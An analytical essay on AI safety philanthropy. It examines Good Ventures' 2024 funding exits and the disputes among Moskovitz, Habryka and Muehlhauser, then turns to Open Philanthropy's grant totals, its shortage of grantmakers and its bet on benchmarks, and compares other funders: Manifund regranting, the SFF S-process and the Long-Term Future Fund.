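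In an exchange with Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Habryka predicted that a survey would find staff expecting Good Ventures' new limits to rule out a non-trivial part of their most valuable grants. He called the change huge. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" and said that "huge" was a judgement call. He also confirmed that Good Ventures had not relied on Open Philanthropy to weigh the costs and benefits.

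### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered critics at length in the online discussion of the announcement. He later deleted his account, so the site lists his comments as anonymous, but people who replied at the time addressed him by name.

He mainly argued that his energy, attention and political influence were now more limited than his money, and that every area he funded used up some of them. He found grants harder to defend when he lacked conviction. After thinking about insect welfare for a long time, he was still not convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs, so he preferred that someone who felt strongly about it take the lead. By contrast, he accepted the anxiety about retribution that came with his national political work because he believed in that work. He was also leaving other subjects partly to give AI safety more of his attention.

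Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money supported. He didn't want to discover again that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He blamed the rationalist habit of "decoupling" (judging an idea separately from its associations) for making room for people with fringe opinions, even at other groups' events. Habryka objected that this amounted to blacklisting a whole community, and asked Moskovitz to judge his projects by their effect on AI risk.

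One commenter suggested that Good Ventures could limit this responsibility by endowing an independent organisation to make grants on its own judgement, then telling critics that Good Ventures did not control the decisions. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, but his team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept the distinction. He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. In 2019 Good Ventures had made a grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Boudin. Many people in the city held Moskovitz responsible for backing Boudin, although he had not voted for him. A public clarification helped only a little.

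Having another large donor in the field had not protected him either. After FTX collapsed, he said, outsiders saw him as just another follower of its founder's worldview. He had not thought two major funders were enough, but he had seen FTX's arrival as a sign that others would follow. The collapse ended that expectation, and he became "quite fixated" on the lack of other donors.

Moskovitz's remarks about trust are the most relevant to hits-based giving, which relies on deferring to the best-informed person. He wrote that he had disagreed with the results of so many grants that he did not trust people in the community by default, and that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. He had first tried to deal with problem grants one at a time, but found that he could not tell well enough, when a grant was made, whether he would later regret it. So he excluded whole categories,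 which also ruled out grants he would never have regretted.

Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna either did not value the work or wanted to avoid things that were bad for their public reputation or "weird" in harmful ways. Moskovitz replied that he generally believed the areas were all valuable in expectation. He called the second guess basically right, but said the harm extended to the whole effective altruism movement, as well as his family. For example, he feared that funding research on digital minds would lead people to associate AI safety with conscious, Terminator-like machines, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He withdrew the remark after readers took it to mean that public relations explained everything.

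Moskovitz called "PR risk" an unnecessarily narrow way to think about the decision because it left out the work of persuading people and defending choices, the stress, and his own sense of what he should be responsible for. He supported other donors taking up the same work because they would share those burdens and the risk of criticism. By his own account, reputation was one of his reasons, but his comments do not show how important it was relative to the others.

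A commenter doubted that the exits would even protect Moskovitz's reputation, since most of the recent bad press had concerned areas that Good Ventures was still funding. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of criticism would continue, but thought that doing less would attract less of it.

The donor's examples all concerned unwanted associations, possible harm or the effort of defending a grant. None was a project that had merely achieved nothing. The discussion is therefore good evidence that he had become more cautious about reputational risk, but little evidence about whether he would still fund a long shot in AI safety. He said that Good Ventures would go on funding many weird things.

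When asked for more detail about particular decisions, he declined. He said it would give critics in the effective altruism community more to attack, so he would "choose to be less legible instead". He was referring to how much he explained publicly, not to how easy his grants were to defend.

### Habryka's claim about obvious safety

Habryka made a more specific claim about Open Philanthropy's staff in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode that Timothy Telleen-Lawton co-hosted in April 2025. According to the hosts' summary, Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and this restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. By this account, a good project's reputational risk now had to be obviously low, not just low, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

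If correct, the claim would explain how a few exits could affect many other grants. Suppose that 60 of every 100 promising projects pose little reputational risk, but this is immediately obvious for only 35 of them. Staff who expect no chance to explain the other 25 will not propose them, although the donor might have approved every one. Karnofsky had worried in 2016 that staff would avoid grants they could not easily justify to the public, but according to Habryka, they were now avoiding grants they could not quickly justify to the donor.

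Other people's statements support some parts of this account better than others.

| Part of Habryka's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures stopped funding work that Open Philanthropy's staff valued | Good Ventures announced the exits, and Berger accepted that staff would lose some of their most valuable grants |
| Reputation was one reason | Moskovitz confirmed this but thought the description too narrow |
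| Staff had little chance to argue for exceptions | Good Ventures said that its leaders lacked time, and Berger set a higher bar for grants that needed their attention |
| A grant's reputational risk had to be obviously low | Habryka's account only |
| The change began around mid-2023 or early 2024 | Habryka's account only; Good Ventures announced its exits later in 2024 |

Habryka had a stake in the dispute. Open Philanthropy had stopped funding every Lightcone programme except LessWrong, and he believed that its grants as a whole did more harm than good. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

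Moskovitz had partly conceded the point during the 2024 discussion. He accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff because he trusted Habryka's sense of what they felt and believed more than his own. His concession therefore does not independently confirm Habryka's impressions. He had not intended the effect and promised to try to reduce it.

Readers disagreed about Moskovitz's motives. A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* thought the summary left out much of what Moskovitz had said and made him look worse than he deserved. The commenter interpreted him as feeling morally responsible for what he funded, finding it draining to answer for work he had no time to examine, and hoping other donors would share the load. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had confirmed the broad outline but objected to particular misreadings.

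Another reader reviewed about four years of Open Philanthropy's grants and thought that almost all the ones that might help with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) were made before Karnofsky left. The comment included no count or list. The higher bar could also explain such a pattern, and the effects of any change that began in mid-2023 would be hard to separate from those of the change in leadership.

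### Muehlhauser's corrections and Habryka's reply

Late in 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, said that most guesses he had seen about why it declined particular projects were wrong. He said that often a project was good but suited another funder better, or the team had other priorities that quarter.

Muehlhauser also objected to treating Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as a single funder. Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks. Over the previous year, it had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money to organisations in the field, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. He added that Good Ventures was among the most open and flexible of the AI funders his team advised.

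Some critics thought Open Philanthropy discouraged grantees from criticising AI companies. Muehlhauser replied that several grantees regularly criticised the leading companies in their official communications, as did many senior employees of grantees, and that he wished they would do so more often. He said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental questions, including whether AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy worked with its critics but guessed that Good Ventures was less tolerant. His best guess was that publicly criticising Moskovitz could reduce a group's chances of a grant, though he named no grant that had failed for that reason.

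Muehlhauser wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre AI policy projects to "several funders". When a reader noticed that he had not named Good Ventures among them, he confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, though it did fund work that engaged with Republicans. He thought this restriction mattered little in practice, because other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, and years of searching had turned up only a few projects that seemed good enough.

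Habryka disagreed that money was plentiful and good projects were scarce. He thought Muehlhauser's team did not know most of the people who could do such work, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The largest donor's reluctance also gave founders a reason not to start such groups. If he was right, the donor's own preferences partly caused the shortage of projects that Muehlhauser described. Neither offered data that would settle the question.

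They also disagreed about how much other donors gave. Habryka put Good Ventures' share of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced at 95% or more, and Muehlhauser replied that this was false, particularly for his own team. Habryka then offered to bet that the share for 2024 was above 90%, counting only money that moved because of Open Philanthropy's advice. He estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, so other donors would have to add about $32 million to make up 5% of the total. He considered one pooled fund that raised about $20 million a year from other donors, and credited Open Philanthropy with half of that. Reaching 5% would take about three such funds, and he knew of no others that large.

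Muehlhauser's tens of millions of dollars could exceed that threshold if Open Philanthropy's advice caused all of those donations. Habryka's figure is lower because he discounts gifts that donors might have made anyway, and nobody can observe what they would have done. He also measured the share across all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including global health, and conceded that it could be substantially lower for AI governance and policy. Both may therefore have been roughly right about the part of the organisation they had in mind, but neither gave a figure for AI safety alone.

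Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how far Open Philanthropy's recommendations had ever reflected its staff's judgement. Habryka said that, in private conversations until late 2023, staff had told him it would be very unusual to reject a grant that most of them considered much more cost-effective than average. Muehlhauser, drawing on his experience inside the organisation, said this had never been a safe assumption, because even the staff working on AI often disagreed and had never decided by majority vote.

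### The partial reversal of October 2025

On 1 October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was again willing to consider some of the work it had ruled out. It would support recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects and a couple of smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term prospects. He did not mention wild animals or invertebrates. Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors, so he did not think the change was huge in practice.

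The announcement confirms that Good Ventures had been restricting funding for right-of-centre AI policy work, which its 2024 statement had not mentioned. It also suggests that the donors' objections were less fixed than some critics had feared. But Good Ventures would still judge the newly permitted grants case by case, except those on digital minds. Grants judged this way would need the donors' time and attention, which Moskovitz had said were scarcer than money.

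## What do Open Philanthropy's grant records show?

The disputes over Good Ventures' limits relied mostly on people describing their own decisions or guessing at someone else's. Open Philanthropy also kept a public database of its grants. An outside tally of those grants found that most kinds of technical AI safety funding fell steeply between 2022 and 2024, and the funder has since reported a much larger rise. Neither change alone shows how much risk it was taking. A staff shortage, a higher funding bar or a new research priority could have caused the same fall.

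### The October 2024 count

In October 2024 a LessWrong user published *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* after spending a few hours with Open Philanthropy's grants database. The analyst took the grants in the category "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", excluded those about policy, and sorted the rest by research area. The analyst categorized most grants by title alone and warned readers to expect mistakes.

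The database then listed $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024, and 68% of it went to evaluations and benchmarks. Evaluations test what an AI system can do or whether it behaves dangerously, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. The other 32% covered interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), robustness, forecasting, field-building and several smaller subjects. Without evaluations, the yearly totals were:

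- 2022: $62.1 million
- 2023: $43.4 million
- 2024: $10.8 million (projected for the full year)

This is an 83% drop in two years. More than a third of the drop came in 2023, after Open Philanthropy had raised its funding bar but before Good Ventures announced its exits.

The analyst also worried about how the remaining money was spent. Most of it went to work such as evaluations, forecasting and training, which can reduce risk only through what people later do with it. Few grants paid for direct attempts to make AI systems safe. The analyst feared that evaluations would detect dangerous systems without stopping anyone from building them.

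An Open Philanthropy staff member agreed in the comments with most of the analysis. However, two months of 2024 remained and the website did not yet list every approved grant, so the 2024 figure was a modest underestimate and not directly comparable with those for earlier years.

Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy paid for much technical field-building from a separate programme, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. In January 2025, for example, it granted about $1.04 million for a course that prepares engineers for technical jobs in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists the grant under capacity building, so the analyst's filter would have excluded it.

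### Why the totals disagree

The funder has since published several totals. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put its 2024 commitments to technical safety research at roughly $50 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, and Mox's *Technical AI Safety Grantmaking Q+A with Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau* (2025), an invitation to a recruiting event, gives a still lower one. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a much higher total, which also counts security and field-building. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an outside digest of the field's donors from 2026, also adds up the public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds.

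| Source | What the total covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* | Technical grants in the database by October | $28m | – | – |
| Mox | Technical safety | $40m | Over $130m (expected) | – |
| Coefficient Giving | Technical safety | $46m | $157m | – |
| Berger | Technical safety research | About $50m | – | – |
| Coefficient Giving | Technical safety, security and field-building | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn (expected) |
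| *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* | Public grants from two funds | – | $400m | $1bn (expected) |

The totals differ mostly because they cover different categories of grants. If both of Coefficient Giving's totals use the same definition of technical safety, security and field-building received $122 million in 2024, more than two and a half times as much as technical research. It is unclear whether the wider total includes any grants for AI governance and policy.

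The analyst's $28 million is more comparable with the $46–50 million that the funder later reported for technical work. The analyst's figure covers ten months. At the same rate, a full year would come to about $34 million, still $12–16 million less than the funder reported. Late publication probably explains some of the gap. Another part may be grants that other donors made on Open Philanthropy's advice, which the database generally left out. Berger estimated that donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Habryka had guessed 5% or less. But Berger's figure covers every cause, and Open Philanthropy launched a large shared fund against lead poisoning that year, so the figure doesn't show the share for AI safety.

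Large multi-year grants also distort comparisons between years. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a guide to funders last updated in January 2025, gives the example of an $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The money was meant to last five years, or about $2.2 million a year, but the database counts all of it in 2021. Several such grants close together would make funding in the following years look low even if the grantees' budgets never changed.

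The fall looks smaller with the funder's more complete totals. Berger reported that about $25 million of the 2024 money went to benchmarks for AI agents, which would leave $21–25 million for everything else, 60–66% less than the analyst's figure for 2022. If 68% of the full-year total instead went to evaluations, the same share as in the grants listed by October, the fall was about 75%.

The starting point is also uncertain. When Open Philanthropy was recruiting technical grantmakers in late 2023, its staff estimated that it had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants the year before, while the analyst counted $62 million. The staff and the analyst must have defined technical work differently. If the starting point was $25 million, spending on everything except evaluations could have fallen by about 40% by 2024, or not at all. Funding for this work probably shrank, but the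 80% figure depends heavily on how one person sorted grant titles.

### The size and newness of grants

Grant size is the best-documented proxy for the risk in Open Philanthropy's grants. Yearly totals do not measure risk, and most other useful proxies are missing from the public record. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety, with a median grant of $257,000 and an average of $1.67 million, which implies about 200 grants. The smaller half can total at most $26 million, so at least 92% of the money went to the larger half. Small exploratory grants were common but made up little of the spending. These figures cover the organisation's whole history, so they do not show whether it was making fewer such grants by 2024.

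Coefficient Giving says its technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, totaling $157 million. The average grant was below $785,000, less than half the historical average, though that earlier figure covers a different mix of work. This suggests that the growth in 2025 came from many moderate-sized grants. The pattern changed again in 2026, and by that autumn, most of Coefficient Giving's largest grants on catastrophic risks had been made that year.

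Even the number of grants is uncertain. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found only 226 public grants for 2025 across all the AI safety work it counted. The public list probably omits many technical grants, because if more than 200 of those 226 were the technical team's, the remaining two dozen or so would have averaged over $9 million each.

No published series gives the share of money that went to first-time grantees. Someone could build one from the names and dates in the database, but it would leave out most grants from other donors. The closest thing to evidence is a remark by Ajeya Cotra, who took charge of technical grantmaking in late 2023. She told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a podcast, that apart from one large programme she mainly considered renewals and requests from people who already knew Open Philanthropy. This would leave little room for strangers, but nobody has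 published a comparable figure for earlier years.

There is also no series for grants to individuals or for the largest recipients' share of the money each year. Direct grants alone would understate Open Philanthropy's support for individuals, because it also funds them through the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes much smaller grants to individuals and new projects. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the fund's 2022 income, and the database records that contribution as a grant to an institution.

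Berger says grantmaking staff also make and track predictions about the core outcomes of the grants they approve. No yearly series of those predictions is public for AI safety.

### Too few grantmakers

Open Philanthropy said it spent little on technical AI safety because it had too few people to make the grants. Before the 2025 expansion, a reader complained that it had given the field surprisingly little support and had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for it. Peter Favaloro, who worked on those grants, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held the programme back for a year or two, and said that people with the right technical skills were hard to hire. He added that when he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few were both excellent and ready to fund.

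Cotra has described how the shortage arose. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy needed extra help with the people who had lost their grants, and Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in roughly six weeks. The technical portfolio had no leader at that point because everyone who had worked on it had left, some for FTX's foundation. She took it over in late 2023. Karnofsky, her manager, then left, and the remaining leaders had less time and less background in AI to debate strategy with her. She found it hard to recruit and manage a team, and began a sabbatical in autumn 2024.

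Berger said in March 2025 that technical spending had been "too slow" and that Open Philanthropy was now catching up. Favaloro had taken over the portfolio after Open Philanthropy failed to find a senior outside hire. Berger admitted a similar delay in information security, which includes protecting AI models from theft. Open Philanthropy had recognised early on that information security was important, but in recent years nobody on the staff had clearly been responsible for it.

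Staff had blamed capacity before the October 2024 count appeared, which is some evidence that these explanations weren't just a convenient way to avoid admitting to timidity. While recruiting in late 2023, they predicted that with more people Open Philanthropy could easily double its technical grants or increase them even more.

Caution and a lack of staff should leave somewhat different traces.

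| Evidence | If caution was the cause | If lack of staff was the cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Could stay level, with more going to safe grantees | Falls | Low in 2024 |
| Grants that continue | Well-known institutions and respectable subjects | Renewals and others that take little staff time | Renewals and familiar applicants, plus one demanding programme on benchmarks |
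| Response to new staff | Growth mostly in safe subjects | Rapid growth across subjects | Technical giving more than tripled in 2025; no breakdown by subject |
| Rejected proposals | Staff study unusual ideas and turn them down | Good ideas wait or get no proper review | No public record |

A low share of new grantees could result from either risk aversion or a shortage of staff. Coefficient Giving observed in 2026 that helping to create a new grantee at first takes far more work per dollar than giving more to an existing one. An understaffed funder would therefore favour renewals even if it was willing to take risks.

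### The 2025 request for proposals

The best available test is what happened once Favaloro had a team. In early 2025 the team published *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which invited proposals on dangers such as AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. Berger and Oehlsen put the budget at $40 million, and the machine-compiled reference site Longterm Wiki lists 21 research areas in the request. Applications closed in mid-April, two weeks after those for a separate request on better evaluations of AI capabilities, according to an Open Philanthropy newsletter.

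Technical giving rose by $111 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving said the request for proposals contributed to the increase. The size of the response makes a lasting shortage of good projects less likely. Researchers may have had few proposals ready before 2025 because the main funder had not asked for them. Favaloro may then have been right about ready-made proposals, but partly because there were too few grantmakers to seek them out.

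Growth on this scale soon after the team expanded fits the capacity explanation better than a general fear of risk. But Coefficient Giving has not said how many of the year's 200-odd grants came through the request, or published a breakdown of the awards across the 21 areas, so most of the money could have gone to the more conventional topics.

Other conditions also changed that year. Better AI models had made safety experiments more practical, and Coefficient Giving believed the field now lacked money and talent more than useful research methods. It also changed its approval process for the request. Technical spending might have risen for these reasons even with the old team, though probably not as quickly.

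### Capacity was partly a choice

A lack of staff cannot fully explain the slow growth, because Open Philanthropy was growing fast in other areas. In a review of 2023, Open Philanthropy reported that over two years it had more than doubled its staff to about 110 and nearly doubled its annual giving to over $750 million. This growth came even though its available assets had fallen by half and then recovered only half of the loss. During 2024 it added about 40 more people. Technical grantmakers were hard to find, but Berger also attributed the slow growth to not giving the work a higher priority.

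How many grants a team can make also depends on how closely it examines each one. When speed mattered most, Cotra made 50 emergency grants quickly, working alone and with little experience. In 2024 she preferred to examine grants in depth. She believed that most technical grants from 2015 to 2022 had rested on rules of thumb, such as whether an applicant was an impressive researcher who cared about AI safety. She wanted to explain how each line of research addressed a critical problem, and to be able to answer a wide range of intelligent critics. She acknowledged that a sceptic could say that with much less effort she might have funded twice the volume across ten different areas.

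Her standard was stricter than the one in Karnofsky's 2016 essay, and it could rule out promising grants that nobody had time to understand. But by her account she wanted to satisfy herself, and she expressed no fear of blame from outsiders or the donor. This part of the shortfall arose because she wanted better reasons for grants, which is hard to classify as either caution or a lack of capacity.

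By 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building, and still said staff time was the main limit on its impact. If staff time was also the limit in 2024, when the total was $168 million, it cannot be the only reason that total was so low. The funder had also become willing to make larger grants after shorter investigations.

Berger also attributed the slow spending to disappointment with the results of past technical grants. A few years of poor results would justify a hits-based funder in cutting back only if they showed that the methods were unpromising, for example because no models were yet capable enough to test them on. Berger thought Open Philanthropy was later too slow to recognise how AI progress was improving the prospects for such research. He did not name the disappointing grants, so outsiders cannot judge whether Open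 Philanthropy's pessimism was reasonable.

### Were evaluations a safe choice?

The turn towards evaluations could look like a retreat to easily justified grants. A benchmark is a visible product that outsiders can use, and established companies were already paying for similar work. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10 million safety fund with new evaluation methods as a main focus, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

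But Cotra chose the subject as a bet. She wanted tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. In 2023 nobody knew how soon agents would become useful, and she wanted early warning if they improved quickly. Her request for proposals was much narrower than Open Philanthropy's earlier ones on technical safety. She pushed applicants to make their tasks far harder and more realistic than existing benchmarks, since a test that new models soon mastered would be of little use. She awarded about $25 million through this request and another $2–3 million through a broader one for evidence about AI's effects on the world.

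Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy's leaders had some doubts about her method but let her go ahead. Karnofsky had recommended this kind of deference in 2016, but Cotra would have preferred to argue more and reach a shared view.

Evaluations reduce the danger from AI only if a benchmark accurately measures a dangerous ability, companies or governments use it, and the results persuade someone to act. Suppose the chances of these steps are 80%, 60% and 20%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all three is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 10%. Such a grant would very probably have no effect on safety, although it would very probably produce a working benchmark.

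The staff member who responded to the October 2024 count was more hopeful about the last step. They thought that seeing what models can do and how fast they are improving could lead people to invest more in safeguards, even costly ones. According to Berger, by March 2025 the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of the new benchmarks to measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or help cause a pandemic. This is good evidence that the benchmarks were being used, but it comes from the funder and does not show that the results changed anyone's decisions. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that evaluations can help identify risks but that only safeguards can mitigate them.

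The benchmark grants were therefore easy to explain, but their effects were uncertain, as with Open Philanthropy's early support for Stuart Russell's centre. Spending so much on a single subject also made the results of the whole portfolio more variable. In the earlier example, ten independent long shots had an expected total of 10 units of good and a standard deviation of about 9.5. Moving half the money from five of those long shots to one project with the same 10% chance of success and five times the payoff would leave the expected total at 10 but raise the standard deviation to about 16.4.

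The real benchmark projects were less closely tied together, since one could be useful while another failed, and nobody knows their true odds. Still, about half of the technical money in 2024 went to projects that depended partly on better measurements of AI agents leading people to act. The records are good evidence that technical spending was low that year and that evaluations took an unusually large share of it. They do not show that Open Philanthropy had moved to grants with more predictable effects, and its concentration on benchmarks may have made the effects less predictable.

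## Did other funders take the risks that Good Ventures declined?

Open Philanthropy's records cover only its own grants, and an unusual project needs just one willing funder. A field can still take a lot of risk when a cautious donor supplies most of its money, if bolder donors back the long shots that donor refuses. This works only if the bolder donors have money to spare. Suppose a small donor spends $20 million a year on long shots, and a large donor then stops funding $10 million worth of similar work. The small donor could fund all of that work only by dropping $10 million of its existing grants, and a count of the rescued projects would not include that loss.

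A committee that needs broad agreement will tend to reject a project that one member loves and the others doubt. Several of the alternatives to Good Ventures let one enthusiastic person fund such a project despite the others' doubts.

### Giving individuals a budget

The FTX Future Fund took such risks through regranting, in which a funder gives individuals budgets to grant at their own discretion. Its staff checked the regrantors' proposals mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and similar problems, without reassessing their merits. An applicant therefore had to convince one regrantor instead of a committee. The programme had run for less than a year when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

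Manifund, a funding platform founded by Austin Chen, has run a much smaller regranting programme for AI safety since 2023. Its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and the programme's budgets had totalled $5.2 million by the time it began raising money for 2026. If it raised another $2 million, it planned to give 10–15 people about $100,000 each and add to the budgets of those who made exciting grants. If it raised $5 million, it would start 15 proven regrantors on $200,000 each and 20 more people on $50,000 each.

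Manifund argues that the first $100,000 that many part-time grantmakers give will do more good than the last $100,000 a professional gives, because everyone has a few good contacts and some specialised knowledge. For example, in October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker gave $7,200 to fund five weeks of Rob Long's research into AI consciousness. Long had been unsure whether to ask for support at all. A year later, digital minds was one of the subjects Good Ventures did not plan to fund.

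The programme depends on which regrantors Manifund chooses and how active they are. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* complains that many of the best regrantors seem inactive and that Manifund chooses some of them for their high profile. It also estimates, from a look through the open proposals on the site, that about two-thirds had no funding. This is the closest figure to an acceptance rate for Manifund, but it leaves out closed proposals. Manifund replied that its regrantors make many of their grants late in the year, and that its bar for a significant grant is not very different from other funders'.

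Harmful projects can also get funded more easily when any one of many people can approve them. If 20 regrantors judge a dangerous proposal independently, and each has a 5% chance of approving it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A regranting programme therefore needs someone who can stop a grant, as FTX's staff could.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mostly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". In each round, evaluators called recommenders study the applications. For each one, every recommender draws a curve showing how much good they expect from each additional dollar. The curves can fall but never rise, since a project's later dollars should not be worth more than its first.

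Tallinn draws similar curves for how much he wants to rely on each recommender. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns allocating money. On each turn, the next slice of a recommender's money goes where their curves show the highest value, given what the others have already funded. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves, and Tallinn can make final adjustments.

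In a hypothetical funding round, three recommenders have $100,000 each, and four projects need $100,000 each. The numbers show how much good each recommender expects from each project.

| Project | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual theory | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Benchmark | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Training course | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Policy report | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

A committee that chose by average rating would fund the benchmark, the course and the report. In the S-process, Ana goes first and funds the theory. Ben then funds the benchmark. That was Chloe's favourite, so she funds the course instead. The theory gets $100,000 even though two of the three recommenders think it worthless, while the report, which all three find acceptable, gets nothing.

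The donor can still prevent this. If Tallinn distrusted Ana and moved her $100,000 to Ben, Ben would fund the report as well as the benchmark. Habryka, who helped build the S-process, told Austin Chen in a 2026 conversation that the donor goes last partly to catch cheating. A recommender might, for example, hide their enthusiasm for a popular project, hoping someone else will pay for it.

The published results include projects with narrow support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations from twelve recommenders, who worked in three groups called tracks. They recommended $1.607 million for MIRI, the theoretical research institute about which Open Philanthropy had strong reservations in 2016. The three-person Freedom Track recommended $1.561 million of this, the six-person Main Track $46,000 and the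 Fairness Track nothing. The Freedom Track also recommended almost all of the $1.014 million for PIBBSS, a research organisation, and the whole $200,000 for AI Safety Camp. The announcement does not break the money down by person, so one recommender or all three could have been responsible.

That round also included a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's opinions. It directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total, and gave MIRI nothing. Others may already have covered what MIRI could usefully spend, so this does not prove that the average recommender disliked MIRI.

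However, $1.392 million of the money recommended for MIRI was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors also gave. PIBBSS's recommendation included a matching pledge of $994,000. Across the round, matching pledges made up 28% of the recommended money. An organisation that only a few people believed in therefore still had to find other donors before it could collect most of its grant.

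SFF also lets recommenders publicly disown a grant and marks each objection with an asterisk, which few grantmakers would do. The list for the second round of 2023 had no asterisks. The 2025 list had two beside a $667,000 recommendation for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio.

### Small grants to individuals

SFF's main process suits organisations better than individuals. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders* praises it overall but says the long application is too much work for one person seeking a small grant. It also says recommenders lack time to assess dozens of technical proposals from individuals. Someone familiar with the software replied that about four individuals had received money in the latest round.

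Lightcone ran Lightspeed Grants in 2023 as a separate S-process round with its own recommenders. It aimed to be quicker, with decisions within 60 days. Tallinn was again the largest donor. The round recommended $9.62 million in grants, which ranged from $1,000 to almost $500,000 and often went to individuals. Many were for technical research, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund also lists $88,900 and $30,000 for campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, $20,000 for the protest group PauseAI, and $404,200 for AI safety litigation. A donor who worried about controversy would probably have avoided several of these.

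The Long-Term Future Fund has specialised in small grants for longer. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and typically gives $5,000–$200,000 to individuals and new projects. A fund manager evaluates each application, usually by comparing it with a grant that is barely worth making. The fund applies one funding bar to everyone so, unlike a recommender in the S-process, a manager who loves a project has no separate budget for it.

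The fund raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022, as Open Philanthropy soon did, because less money was available. The new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in 2023. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, after spending about $1 million a month that spring. It had also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that cleared the higher bar, and some applicants waited months without hearing that their applications were on hold. The fund was turning away more of the small projects that larger funders missed.

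It later published nine examples of grants at its margin, to show what more donations would buy. The Long-Term Future Fund fictionalised the details to protect applicants and did not say which grants it had narrowly accepted and which it had narrowly rejected. They include:

- $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs
- $25,000 for an expert in international law to finish a book on governing AI
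- $50,000 for a year of community-building in Southeast Asia
- $60,000 for six months of research on detecting deception in language models
- $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave

Funding all nine would cost $566,000, about a third of Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant before the 2025 expansion. Most of the applicants had published research, advised governments or companies, or built up an organisation. If the examples are typical, even this fund was turning down people whose merits an outsider could easily see. Applicants without such a record would have needed a fund manager to see promise that their CVs did not show.

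### A higher bar outside Good Ventures

An estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggests that other donors did not fully replace Good Ventures for the projects it refused. He estimated that organisations without access to Good Ventures faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2024 round. If Good Ventures would fund a project expected to produce 10 units of good per million dollars, a similar organisation that depended on SFF would have needed an expected 15 to 30. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Todd as a Main Track recommender, so he had read many of the applications.

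Todd thought that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and guessed that the excluded organisations had access to only about a quarter of the available money. Some of these organisations worked in areas that Good Ventures had stopped funding in 2024. Others did not get its money for reasons that had little to do with fear of failure or embarrassment.

| Work with little or no Good Ventures money, according to Todd | Reason |
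|---|---|
| Many think tanks outside the United States | They did not want to appear to be under American influence |
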